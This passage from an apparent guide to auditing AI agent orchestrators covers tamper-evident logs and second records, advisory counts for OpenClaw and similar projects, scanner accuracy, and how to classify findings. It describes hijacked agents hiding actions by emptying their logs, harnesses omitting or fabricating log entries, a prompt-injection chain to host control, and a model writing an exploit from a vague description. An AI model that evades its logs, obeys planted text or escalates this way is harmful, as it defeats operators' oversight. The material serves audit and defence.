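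### What the classic methods promise

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a method for keeping a log on a machine that an attacker may later take over. An earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps. The logging machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine. For each new entry, it uses the key to compute an authentication code over the log's hash chain. It then hashes the key to produce the next one and destroys the old one. An attacker who takes over after entry 100 finds only the key for entry 101 and can't derive the earlier keys from it, so the trusted machine will detect any change to entry 40 when it checks the codes.

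Schneier and Kelsey say their method protects only entries written before attackers take control of the machine, since attackers can then make it write whatever they want. Cryptography can reveal that someone has deleted entries but can't stop them. If the machine has a constant, reliable connection to a trusted one, it can send each entry there instead, which solves the problem. A networked workstation usually has such a connection, so sending the log elsewhere is the easier option for most orchestrators.

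*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the logging machine may be dishonest from the start. After each new event, the machine must publish a signed summary of the whole log so far. Outside auditors must collect these summaries and demand proof that each new one is consistent with the old ones, because tampering goes unnoticed if nobody checks.

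Crosby and Wallach's main contribution is a tree structure that reduces the data needed to check a log. In a log of 80 million events, proving that one event is present could take 800 MB with a plain hash chain, but takes 3 KB with the tree. A young project's log is usually small enough to recompute in full, so having someone keep checkpoints matters far more than using the tree.

### A hash chain over false entries

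In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what a hash chain proves when the code that carries out an agent's tool calls and writes its log, which is the core of an orchestrator, falsifies that log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, then made aider leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

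During the same runs, a separate process that aider did not control kept a second log, which the paper calls a ledger. The ledger recorded every message between aider and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. The researchers compared the two logs, treating anything only in the ledger as an omission and anything only in aider's log as a fabrication. This comparison caught all 28.

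The hash chain was bound to fail here, because it protects an entry only from the moment the software writes it. The researchers also knew in advance what was false, and they call this the easiest of their tests. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before 84 new runs of three harnesses, then altered copies of 66 of the resulting logs. The comparison detected 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals.

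The comparison also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but logged neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, its logs lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. Every logged entry was accurate, but nothing in the logs showed that calls were missing.

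Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second log. When Dai and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether logs had been altered, it flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. People did worse, flagging 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals by majority vote among three readers. An auditor who reads a log and notices nothing odd has therefore learned little about whether it is accurate.

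A further experiment shows why the ledger recorded processes as well as conversations. The researchers placed a small program between the tests and the harness. It changed failing test results to passing ones before they reached the model or the log, so the log and the messages to the model contained the same false result. But the ledger also recorded the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, and this revealed the failure in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change.

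The study covers five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, all under one operator. It relies on a sandbox in which the harness can reach the model only through a logging proxy. Developers don't get such a sandbox by default. None of the sixteen frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined had a log that outsiders could check without trusting the software.

### Why no analysis of the agent's log can settle "every"

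Zhao proves that better analysis can't close this gap. The paper uses the example of an invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Zhao makes the claim checkable by narrowing it to emails with attachments sent outside the firm in March 2026. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved a permission, called a grant, that names the recipient and the file's hash.

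Three systems hold relevant records: the agent's log, the server that issues grants, and the mail gateway that all external email passes through. The claim can turn out to be supported, contradicted or undecidable. Four emails show how the records combine:

- For tx-19, all three records agree on the recipient and the file, and the server shows that a person approved the grant before the email went out. This email met the policy.
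- For tx-23, the agent's log contains a confirmation that the user clicked in the chat window, and the gateway delivered the email, but the server has no grant for it. This email broke the policy, and it contradicts the whole claim by itself, provided that the server's log is complete.
- For tx-31, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour. The missing grant may have existed, so this email is undecidable.
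- The last email appears only in the gateway's log. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it verifies, but it contains three emails where the gateway shows four. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. This email is undecidable too.

The proof compares two histories. In one, the agent sends two emails with valid grants and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email without a grant and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so any method that reads only the log must give the same answer for each. For the claim that every email had a grant, "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a method that never gives a wrong answer can only answer "undecidable".

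Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because they protect only what is in the log, and the third email never was. A checkpoint doesn't help either, as the three-entry version of the toy chain showed. The mail gateway helps because its record of the third email differs between the two histories.

One clear violation can thus disprove a claim about every email, but proving the claim requires a record that would have revealed any violation. The proof assumes that the gateway and the server are accurate, and that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. The result about omissions would hold even if the agent's side could invent entries, since that would only make it harder to check. The finding on tx-23 depends on the agent's side not inventing entries, because only the agent's own log shows that the agent sent that email, rather than a person using the same account.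 Zhao ran no agent, so the case shows which conclusions the records support, but not how often real logs omit something.

### What a log is for when nobody is asking

Much of this work assumes that one party has to convince another. A developer working alone, with no customer or regulator asking for proof, can reasonably do without signatures and public proofs. But an ordinary log may not be enough, because the developer still needs a reliable one to recover after a hijacked agent has acted.

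After the ten-minute hijacking described earlier, for example, the developer would have to find out:

- which repositories the agent pushed to
- which secrets its commands could have printed
- what it wrote into its memory, the skills folder and the shared task file
- whether another agent picked up a task that it had added
- which text had started all this, so that the next agent doesn't read it too

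Without a trustworthy log, the safe response is to revoke every credential and restore the machine and the repositories to their state before the attack, though the developer may not know when it began. With a good log, the developer may only need to revert two commits and replace one token.

The developer needs to protect the log only from the agent, not from someone who might falsify it to win a dispute. Keeping the log out of the agent's reach is therefore enough, and this is much easier than proving to an outsider that the log is genuine. Some of the most useful entries also come early. The entry for reading the bug report predates the hijacking, so even a method that protects only earlier entries would preserve it.

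### Cheap second writers

Zhao recommends that every deployment name a second writer, a system outside the agent's control that keeps its own record of important actions. A single developer often has two already and can add others cheaply:

| Second writer | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The code host's activity record | Pushes to each repository, with the time and account | Which of the five agents pushed, and everything that happened elsewhere |
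| The model provider's usage record | When the agents called the model and how much text they exchanged, sometimes the text itself | Commands that a script ran without calling the model again |
| A separate operating-system account that writes the log | Every action that goes through the orchestrator | Actions that bypass the orchestrator |
| A remote store that accepts new entries but no changes | The same entries, even if the attacker takes over the whole workstation | The same actions, and the truth of entries written after the takeover |

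GitHub's activity record is free and covers the actions that are often hardest to undo. The developer should use it as well as the commit history, because a token with push access can often rewrite that history.

Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from their 84 later runs, and each was identical to the ledger's copy. What a provider stores, and for how long, depends on the company and the account's settings. The recorded conversation can also contain a false result, as the experiment with the altered tests showed.

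If the agents' commands run under a separate account, the orchestrator can write the log under the developer's account, where the agents can at most read it. The credential for the remote store needs to allow adding entries but not deleting them, or an agent that finds it can empty the remote copy too.

Hash chains are still useful here because they make checkpoints small. Kodathala's gateway keeps its log on a different machine from the agent, but Kodathala notes that someone with full access to the gateway's database could still rewrite everything undetected unless an outsider holds the latest hash. Emailing that hash to an outsider daily would be enough.

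These records help only if someone compares them. Once a week, the developer could match the pushes on GitHub with those in the orchestrator's log. A push that is missing from the log reached GitHub by another route, which may just have been the developer typing a command.

### Receipts and public anchoring

More ambitious schemes let outsiders check the record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt for what it received, encrypt the receipt for the agent's owner and publish it in a public log. The agent can't forge receipts because it never holds the signing keys. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time.

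Services are the right parties to write these receipts, but Figuera acknowledges that none issues them in 2026 and that they have little reason to start. An agent that deletes a local folder calls no service, so no one signs a receipt for the deletion. The owner also can't be sure that a search of the public log returned every receipt.

Anchoring means publishing checkpoints where nobody can alter them. Bindschaedler and colleagues group log entries into batches and store one hash per batch on a public blockchain. At 100 entries per batch, they project that anchoring 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a cheap network or $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. In their tests, anchoring was the only measure that detected a forked log, in which the operator shows different histories to different people. The design explicitly does not aim for completeness, so an action that never reaches the recorder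 leaves no trace on the blockchain either.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider anchoring useful when organisations in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral party. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. A young project with one operator gets more from GitHub's record and a remote copy of the log than from anchoring. Anchoring becomes more useful if the project's agents start taking instructions from other people's installations, as in Gas Town's Wasteland network.

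### The privacy cost

Recording full arguments makes a log more useful but also more sensitive. If an agent answers customers' emails, its log contains their names, addresses and complaints. A logged command may include a password. A remote store holds a second copy of this data, and a leak there is as harmful as a leak from the workstation. Pirch and colleagues therefore recommend logging selectively and restricting who can read the log.

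Replacing an argument with its hash gives limited protection, because anyone with the log can hash a list of likely email addresses and look for a match. A developer who needs to undo an action also can't recover the argument from the hash, and can only use it to check a guess.

Encrypting the sensitive part of each entry works better. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each entry's contents have their own key, so the operator can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. The chain covers only hashes and basic details such as the tool's name and the time. Kodathala also encrypts the contents, so that personal data can be erased on request. The gateway clears the contents but keeps the row, and the chain still verifies.

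For one developer, a simpler policy is usually enough. The orchestrator can remove known credentials before it writes an entry, then delete the full arguments after a month or so but keep the other fields. An attack discovered after that will be harder to reconstruct.

### Checking the log

The auditor runs an ordinary task on a test installation, such as the invoice fix, and tries to reconstruct it from the log alone, looking for all seven fields. The task should include a command that fails, a command that the orchestrator refuses, and a prompt that leads the model to request several tools in one reply, the case in which SWE-agent lost entries.

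Next, the auditor has the agent run a script that creates a file and contacts a web address. If the log shows only the command that started the script, the auditor notes that another record would be needed to reconstruct a script's effects. The auditor also stops the orchestrator in the middle of a long command. If the orchestrator writes its entry only after a command finishes, the log will have no entry for the interrupted one, so the orchestrator should write one entry before each action and another after it.

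The earlier write test under the agents' account included the logs. Using the same account, the auditor also tries to delete a line, empty the file and stop the process that writes it. If any of these attempts works, the auditor records a finding, because a hijacked agent could hide its actions the same way. If the agent can only add lines, the auditor notes that some entries could be false.

If the project has a hash chain, the auditor tests it on a copy of the log in three ways:

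1. Change one entry and run the project's verification program, which should report an error.
2. Change the entry again, recompute all later hashes and repeat the verification.
3. Restore the original log, remove the last entry and verify it once more.

The program can catch the last two changes only by comparing the log with a checkpoint. The auditor therefore asks who holds the checkpoints, how often the software creates them and when anyone last compared one with the log. If nobody holds any, the chain detects only accidental damage and clumsy edits, and the auditor should say so in the report.

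To test whether the log is complete, the auditor picks a type of action that another system also records, usually pushes, and compares a week of both records, looking for entries that appear in only one. The auditor asks the developer about each mismatch before calling it a gap, because the developer's own pushes come from the same account as the agents'.

The auditor also checks who can read the log, how long the project keeps it, and whether the fake credential from the earlier test has reached any remote copy.

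When a project promises "complete" or "tamper-proof" logs, Zhao suggests asking which record the agent does not write. If there is none, the auditor can report that the existing entries are intact, but has to mark completeness as undecidable and name the record that would settle it.

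## How these gaps appear and are found in fast-growing projects

An auditor who finds that a young project's agents all run under the developer's account and can empty their own log has found something common. Hu recorded how 70 public agent projects isolate the commands their agents run, and what trail they keep of security events:

| Aspect | Level | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | None, so commands run directly on the host | 17% |
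| Isolation | Separate processes | 45% |
| Isolation | Containers | 31% |
| Isolation | WebAssembly sandbox, where code gets only the abilities it is granted | 7% |
| Audit trail | None | 40% |
| Audit trail | Basic text logs | 35% |
| Audit trail | Structured records of actions, actors and times | 20% |
| Audit trail | Tamper-evident records | 5% |

About 62% of the projects had nothing stronger than separate processes, which do little against a hijacked agent if those processes share an account. Three quarters had either no audit trail or only text logs, which may lack the fields an auditor needs to reconstruct an action.

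Hu fixed the list of projects on 23 March 2026. The candidates came from keyword searches, references in related papers, widely discussed projects and links from projects already on the list. Hu normally excluded projects with fewer than about 500 lines of code. AI agents followed a written protocol to find the relevant code in each project, and human researchers checked that code and made the final decisions. People then re-examined 15 of the projects and agreed with 94% of the entries before discussing any differences.

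This is a sensible way to read 70 codebases, but the sample isn't random, so the percentages may not hold for agent projects in general. They are also approximate, since 45% of 70 would be 31.5 projects. The 5% with tamper-evident records must be three or four projects.

The categories describe what a project contains, which can differ a lot from what protects a default installation. Hu puts OpenClaw's safety mechanisms in the "enterprise" group, but all 16 attacks that Pirch and colleagues tried on a default OpenClaw installation succeeded.

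Hu's statistics on which features occur together are less reliable. According to the paper, 89% of projects combine isolation with structured safety controls, but 17% have no isolation, so at most 83% could combine the two.

### OpenClaw's 470 advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted every advisory filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced 73 in the first 17 days. Another 150 arrived in the next 12 days, while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the earlier ones. The remaining 247 came from the start of March, as more researchers took an interest. The rate rose from about 4 a day to more than 12, then fell to about 5.

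The distribution across components also moved between a February snapshot and the full collection:

| Component | February (190 advisories) | April (470 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Chat channels | 18.4% | 25.3% |
| Command filter | 24.2% | 16.4% |
| Tools for files, browsing and commands | 21.1% | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 3.7% | 6.0% |
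| Text the model reads | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Host system, model provider and messages between agents | 0% | 1.3% |

The gateway and the chat channels, which decide who can give the agent instructions, account for just over half of the April total. The gateway had the most serious flaws, with 7 rated critical and 47 high. This supports checking access to the control plane early in an audit.

The command filter's share fell by a third although its count rose from 46 to 77, because researchers found flaws elsewhere faster. Only 11 advisories involve text that the model reads, but OpenClaw's maintainers don't accept prompt injection alone as a flaw, so the low count is weak evidence of how often injection works. One advisory involves messages between agents.

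Separate advisories can also describe parts of one attack. Suwansathit and colleagues connect three that OpenClaw fixed individually:

1. A tool accepted any web address as the location of the gateway, so an attacker who influenced the agent could supply their own.
2. OpenClaw connected to that address and sent its gateway token while logging in.
3. The attacker could use the token to add programs to the list of approved commands, and the agent's next command could then run the attacker's program on the host.

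None of the three was rated critical, but together they led from a model's tool call to control of the machine. An auditor who reads advisories one at a time could easily rank all three too low.

A GitHub advisory does not need a CVE number, so Pirch and colleagues' count of just over 100 CVEs by May is compatible with 470 advisories by April. Comparisons between projects have to use the same kind of count for each.

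### Mostly ordinary weaknesses

OpenClaw is one unusual project. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range, using GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. A search for terms such as "llm", "langchain" and "mcp" returned 295 advisories affecting 133 packages. The researchers read each package's documentation and judged 33 packages unrelated to language models. Excluding those left 260 advisories, from which they labelled a random sample of 100 by hand.

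GitHub classifies flaws by CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), a standard list of software weakness types. The most frequent types across all 295 advisories had long been known. Code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as code, appeared 24 times. Command injection and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding objects from untrusted data in a way that can run code) appeared 22 times each. About two thirds of the advisories were rated high or critical. Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of a new class of weakness specific to language models.

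That conclusion depends partly on the labels. CWE describes the defect in the code, so a flaw gets the same label whether an attacker reaches it through a model's output or a web form. When the researchers labelled their sample of 100 with OWASP's list for language-model applications instead, 44% fell under supply chain, 20% under excessive agency and 18% under prompt injection. More than a third fitted several categories. Two people labelled every advisory independently and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

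The two sets of labels serve different purposes for an auditor. Someone who knows how to look for command injection in a web application can find most of the defects in an orchestrator. Working out who can reach a defect takes more knowledge of agents, because an attacker may reach it through a bug report that the model reads.

### Advisories and releases per project

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* includes a survey of 53 agent projects on GitHub, 28 of them coding agents. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* dates the snapshot to April 2026. Help Net Security lists the five projects with the most advisories:

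| Project | Advisories |
|---|---|
| n8n, a workflow platform | 57 |
| Claude Code | 22 |
| AutoGPT | 15 |
| Dify | 13 |
| Roo-Code | 11 |

OpenClaw's 470 would have put it far ahead of all five, so the survey evidently did not include it. Seven of the 53 projects released a new version at least daily, and the fastest, trycua/cua, averaged one every eight hours.

These totals are not adjusted for a project's age, size or number of users. n8n dates from 2019, so its 57 advisories accumulated over a much longer period than OpenClaw's. Totals also depend on whether maintainers publish an advisory for each flaw or fix it quietly, so a project with no advisories may have fixed flaws without publishing any.

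### Does fast growth cause the gaps?

The Agentic AI Foundation, which tracks 116 open-source projects, reports that adoption of agent software is rising faster than it did for earlier machine-learning infrastructure. People who blame this growth for the security gaps usually point to defaults chosen for convenience, checks that developers write separately in each place they are needed, many integrations, releases that outpace review, and AI-written code.

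The evidence is strongest for easy defaults. Suwansathit and colleagues note that OpenClaw's developers fixed many of the chat-channel flaws by deleting code, such as the option to match people by display name. The safer version was available from the start, but the developers chose convenience or didn't think through how someone might attack the looser one. But a project can choose easy defaults without growing at all. Easy defaults may even cause growth, since Pirch and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's rapid adoption to convenience and easy setup.

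Having many integrations is riskier when each one does its own identity check. OpenClaw's chat channels have 119 advisories, about eight for each of its 15 connections. Popularity plausibly adds to the risk because users ask for more connections and volunteers write them. If so, the number of integrations would matter more than the speed of growth, and the shared identity check that Suwansathit and colleagues recommend would help however fast a project grows.

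Release speed is a weaker explanation on the available figures. The project that released every eight hours is not among the five with the most advisories. That might mean fast releases do little harm, or that few people have examined it.

The evidence on AI-written code is thin and concerns repairs more than new features. *The Sandbox Leaked and the Human Waved It Through*, a newsletter from the security vendor Pixee, describes a test in which 1Password's researchers had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,080 patches for six known flaws. On average, 26% of the patches were clean, while 49% left at least one way to exploit the flaw. With correct guidance, the clean share rose to 65%. The test covered only six flaws and did not compare the models with hurried human developers, and newer models may do better.

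Growth doesn't reliably bring better controls. Hu found that some projects with powerful tools had only modest oversight, while others with narrow abilities had invested in safety early.

### The rival explanation: more people looking

Popular projects attract more researchers, who find more flaws even if the code is no worse than in other projects. The timing of OpenClaw's advisories fits this pattern. OpenClaw took its current name on 29 January 2026, gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks, and received the first advisories of the coordinated audit two days after the renaming. The changing rate of advisories mostly reflects how many people were searching and how quickly the maintainers could process reports, since the code is unlikely to have become three times worse in mid-February and then improved again in March.

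The number of flaws found also depends on how many exist, so equal effort produces unequal results. Pirch and colleagues' attacks succeeded far more often on some agents than on others. According to Cyber Security News, n8n and AutoGPT had about 183,000 stars each, but n8n has nearly four times as many advisories. Popularity alone doesn't explain that difference, but n8n's greater age and its use by companies may.

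Growth might both add flaws and bring in the people who find them, and a count of advisories alone can't separate the two effects.

### A comparison that would separate them

The two explanations predict different results for at least three measurements:

| Measurement | If growth creates flaws | If popularity only attracts searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws introduced per 1,000 changed lines, before and after a surge in users | Rises after the surge | Stays about the same |
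| Flaws found by the same audit in fast-growing and slow-growing projects of similar size and purpose | More in the fast-growing projects | About equal |
| Age of flaws when someone reports them | Mostly newer than the surge | Many older than the surge |

Researchers could make the first and third measurements from public records. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) already does part of this work for OpenClaw. For each advisory, it uses the OSV database to find the code change that fixed the flaw, then retrieves the affected files as they were just before the fix. The version history would also show when someone wrote the faulty lines.

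Dating flaws this way makes recent code look safer than it is, because researchers have had less time to find flaws in last month's code than in last year's. A fair comparison would count only the flaws found within a fixed period after the code was written, such as 90 days, and would also adjust for the number of people searching during that period.

The second measurement avoids that problem but takes more work, because someone has to audit obscure projects as carefully as famous ones. Hu applied one protocol to all 70 projects, which is the right approach, but recorded design features instead of flaws and did not compare projects by growth rate.

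For now, an auditor shouldn't treat rapid growth as a finding, but it is a good reason to ask whether the project has shared checks for its integrations and whether anyone reviews changes before release. The lack of either can be a finding.

### Reading code and combining flaws

People find gaps mainly by reading code and testing running software, with help from scanners and built-in checks. Reading the code is the best way to discover that something is missing, such as a password check on a route. It also reveals errors in the documentation. Hu found several projects that appeared from their descriptions to let agents start further agents without limit, but their code enforced a maximum depth. A reviewer who relied on the README would have reported a risk that didn't exist.

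Outside researchers question a project's assumptions, which its own developers find difficult. In OpenClaw's tests, for example, the Telegram username flaw was a feature. Outsiders also connect flaws across components, as in the path described above from a tool call to the host.

Their attention is uneven, and for most projects nobody coordinates it. Maintainers also need time to handle the reports they receive. Two volunteers who received 150 reports in 12 days would have to leave some reports waiting, including serious ones.

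### What a scanner's count means

Nian and colleagues ran Agent Audit, a scanner that some of them had helped develop, on OpenClaw. It reads source code and settings without running them and looks for risky patterns. The scan produced 680 raw findings:

- The scanner's automatic triage classified 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most concerned the rights of extensions, which OpenClaw grants deliberately under its trust model.
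- Of the other 65, Nian and colleagues count 31 as confirmed and 34 as needing a person's review.
- The 65 included 58 cases of exposed credentials, such as direct access to the macOS keychain, and 7 cases of unsafe code execution.

The triage saved a lot of work, but these numbers don't show how many of the 615 were real. If the automatic classification was wrong for 5% of them, it hid about 31 real findings, as many as the scan confirmed.

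An auditor can estimate how many dismissed findings are real by checking a random sample of them. If 60 all turn out to be harmless, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the rest are real. That still allows some 30 missed findings. Checking 150 and finding nothing lowers the limit to about 12. *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026), from a quite different field, applies the same method to findings that researchers kept, and reports that 22.2% of 360 randomly chosen findings were identified as false positives.

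Scanner totals are also a poor way to compare projects. In six other open-source agent projects, Agent Audit reported 617 findings, 269 of them critical. A raw total can include false alarms, so it isn't a lower bound on the real security gaps in such projects, although Nian and colleagues present it as one. The 134 findings in the scanner's highest confidence tier are a more cautious starting point. Several of the six, such as Generative Agents and MLAgentBench, are research projects that few people would install as assistants.

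Nian and colleagues report that Agent Audit found three to four times as many flaws in a test set as Bandit and Semgrep, two widely used code scanners. Bandit and Semgrep detected none of the MCP configuration flaws. The test set came from Agent Audit's developers, so an independent comparison could show a smaller advantage.

### Scanners that disagree about skills

*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), the largest public test of scanners in this field, collected results for 67,453 skills on OpenClaw's marketplace. Of these, 52.8% were flagged by at least one of three scanners. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus engines, flagged 8% of the skills for which it gave a result. SkillSpector, which reviews skills for risky behaviour, flagged about half. The scanners inspect different things, so their flags overlapped very little.

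By September, *After the Party* (2026) had results from three scanners for 61,990 listings, and the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of them (38%). One scanner, which uses a language model to judge each skill, labelled 22,862 listings "suspicious" and only one "malicious", so its flags were close to useless as a reason to block a listing.

*After the Party* also compared the scanners with a set of reference judgements. Static analysis, which matches patterns in a skill's files, correctly passed 95.4% of the harmless skills (its specificity) and caught 21.7% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity).

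Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 skills and 80 are harmful, close to the 8% that Koi found in February. At those rates, static analysis would flag 17 of the harmful skills and miss 63. It would also wrongly flag about 42 of the 920 harmless ones, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. A skill that passed would still have a 6.7% chance of being harmful, only slightly lower than the 8% before the scan.

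In the paper's own test, about 75% of static analysis flags were correct. The reference set must have contained a much larger proportion of harmful skills than my example, so an auditor who quotes the 75% for a whole marketplace would overstate the scanner's accuracy.

Scanners' low sensitivity is understandable, since a harmful skill can consist only of plain-language instructions. A pattern matcher can recognise known addresses or suspicious commands, but it is hard to write patterns that cover every way an attacker could word an instruction.

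### Checks that come with the project

OpenClaw's built-in audit command, like any check that comes with a project, relies on the project's own assumptions. It has two further limits.

A basic audit examines settings more than the code that interprets them. Before February's fix, an operator who allowed "@alice" on Telegram had filled in the setting as intended, and the flaw was in how OpenClaw used it. A settings check would not normally flag a value that the software officially accepts.

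The orchestrator's self-check also runs inside the trust domain it examines. In Pirch and colleagues' tests, an attacker could overwrite OpenClaw's code, and an attacker who can change the orchestrator can generally change its self-check too. An auditor gets a more trustworthy result by running a fresh copy of the tool from a separate account, on a copy of the installation's settings.

An auditor can test any of these tools on known flaws. The collection of OpenClaw files from just before each fix works well for this, because a scanner that reports nothing on a file with a published flaw has missed it. The auditor should also run the tool on the fixed version. If it gives the same warning there, it was probably reacting to something other than the flaw.

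### Minutes between a fix and an attack

Attackers can read the same public records that researchers use to study fixes. In March 2026, attackers working from a detailed advisory took about 20 hours to start exploiting the Langflow flaw. By August, the first clue to a flaw could be much less detailed than that advisory.

Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains software in the OCaml programming language, published a fix for a path traversal flaw in cohttp, a web server library. The flaw let a specially written web address give access to files outside the intended folder. Willison (2026) relays Madhavapeddy's report that requests testing for this kind of flaw reached his website within about ten minutes. At that point there was a proposed code change but no packaged advisory.

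Madhavapeddy also tested how much an attacker would need to know. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, Claude Fable refused to write an exploit, but DeepSeek V4 Pro produced one in under a minute from a vague description. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that he could have exploited the flaw well before the public patch was available.

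The ten-minute figure comes from one website, and automated scanners send path-traversal requests to web servers all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. The DeepSeek experiment is stronger evidence because Madhavapeddy controlled what the model was told. It shows that a rumour can be enough to find a simple flaw like this one, though a flaw that requires several connected steps would presumably take longer.

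Open-source projects traditionally keep a serious flaw secret until a fix is ready, a practice called an embargo. Developing the fix in a public repository undermines this, since anyone who can read code can find the flaw from the change. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's proposed answer as faster patching and releases. But agent projects are already criticised for releasing faster than anyone can review. A workable compromise is to release small security fixes quickly, after preparing them in private and testing them against the original exploit, while ordinary features wait for a normal review.

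To measure how a project handles this, an auditor can check when each of the last few security fixes became public, when it was released, and when the operator installed it. In the invoice example, if a fix was public on Monday, released on Wednesday and installed by the developer the following Monday, attackers had seven days to exploit the flaw. The project could have removed only two of those days by releasing sooner. Automatic updates for security fixes would shorten the other five, but no update process is fast enough to stop an attack that starts in ten minutes, so the developer also needs a dashboard that strangers can't reach.

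## From gap to finding: a worked audit

The developer's dashboard takes orders without a password, and nobody signs the lines in the shared task file. An auditor who lists both as "security issues" gives the developer no help in deciding what to fix tonight. A finding therefore also states the gap's class, which indicates what kind of response it needs:

| Class | When it applies | Usual response |
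|---|---|---|
| Boundary flaw | Someone can do what the project or the operator has declared they can't | Fix it |
| Accepted risk | The documentation names the behaviour and its conditions, the conditions hold here, and the operator has agreed | Keep a record and review it when the conditions change |
| Undeclared assumption | The installation is safe only under a condition that nobody has stated and agreed to for it | Remove the dependence, or state the condition and check it |
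| Optional hardening | A change would add protection, but its absence gives nobody anything new | Do it if it is cheap |

Four questions, asked in this order, decide the class:

1. Does the gap exist in the version and settings that this operator runs? If not, the auditor drops it.
2. Does it let someone do what a written declaration rules out? If so, it is a boundary flaw.
3. Does it give anyone, including an agent that a stranger is steering, something they didn't already have? If not, the remedy is optional hardening.
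4. Do the documents name the behaviour and its conditions, do those conditions hold here, and has the operator agreed? If so, it is an accepted risk. Otherwise it is an undeclared assumption.

Question 1 is about the installed software, not the newest code. OpenClaw's *Security Triage*, the maintainers' instructions for handling reports, warns against closing a report just because the main branch has a fix if the latest release is still vulnerable.

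Question 2 needs care because software often differs from its documentation in harmless ways. *Not a security issue* (2026) proposes that a mismatch matters for security only if the documentation promised protection that somebody relied on. A function that is documented to return an empty value but stops with an error has an ordinary bug. If a function is documented as making web text safe to display and doesn't, users who rely on it have a vulnerability.

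Question 4 is hard to answer when a project excludes behaviour without specifying it. The security policy of Gas City, an orchestrator related to Gas Town, excludes "expected behavior in trusted local development environments" without listing any, so an operator can't agree to it in advance. The curl project, which makes a widely used download tool, lists sixteen kinds of report that it doesn't treat as security issues and gives a reason for each.

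AI scanners can apply such lists by themselves. In *Not a security issue*, a scanner crashed curl with a 150,000-line configuration file, then filed the crash as an ordinary bug because the attacker would already have to control curl's command line. That reasoning is sound when a person types the command, but weaker when an orchestrator's filter lets agents run curl and little else, because a planted sentence could lead an agent to run the attacker's command line. An auditor should read the findings a scanner has downgraded and check that each exclusion fits the installation.

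### Reports that OpenClaw closes

OpenClaw publishes a list of common reports that its maintainers close without action. Closing a report means that the project has nothing to repair. The operator may still have something to do, as four entries from the list show:

| Report that OpenClaw closes | Class for the operator |
|---|---|
| Discord webhook routes lack signature checks, but the routes don't exist | None, because the gap doesn't exist |
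| A gateway that only the local machine can reach doesn't send HSTS, a header that tells browsers to insist on encryption | Optional hardening |
| A prompt injection succeeds but bypasses no policy, login or sandbox | Accepted risk if the operator knows and accepts what a hijacked agent can reach, otherwise an undeclared assumption |
| Agents on one gateway can read each other's sessions by default | Depends on who uses the gateway and what they have agreed |

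The maintainers have a practical reason for closing reports that show only prompt injection. Models in every orchestrator sometimes follow planted text, and an advisory is most useful when users can install a fix. But if a planted sentence makes one of the five agents push to the payments repository with the developer's token, no check has failed and the developer still has to clean up. The auditor would record an undeclared assumption that no planted sentence will ever succeed.

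The same injection becomes a boundary flaw when it crosses a limit that the project has declared. For example, an OSV advisory describes agents changing OpenClaw's configuration. Only the owner's agent could use the vulnerable tool, but the maintainers kept the severity at "high" because the failed check was the explicit boundary between model and operator. A copy of OpenClaw's rules contains another version of the policy, which listed "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope without qualification. The current wording is better because it leaves room for cases like this one.

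### One user reads another's conversation

Session access is harder to classify because OpenClaw's treatment of it has changed. In February 2026 the maintainers treated the session tools' broad reach as a flaw and fixed it by making the narrow "tree" setting the default. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026) rates the flaw 6.9 (medium).

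In April the maintainers accepted a related report that one tool, when used outside a sandbox, ignored whatever limit the operator had configured. GitHub Advisory Database's *session_status still bypasses configured tools.sessions.visibility for unsandboxed invocations* (2026) rates the flaw 6.3, also medium, and includes their assessment that it was real but narrow.

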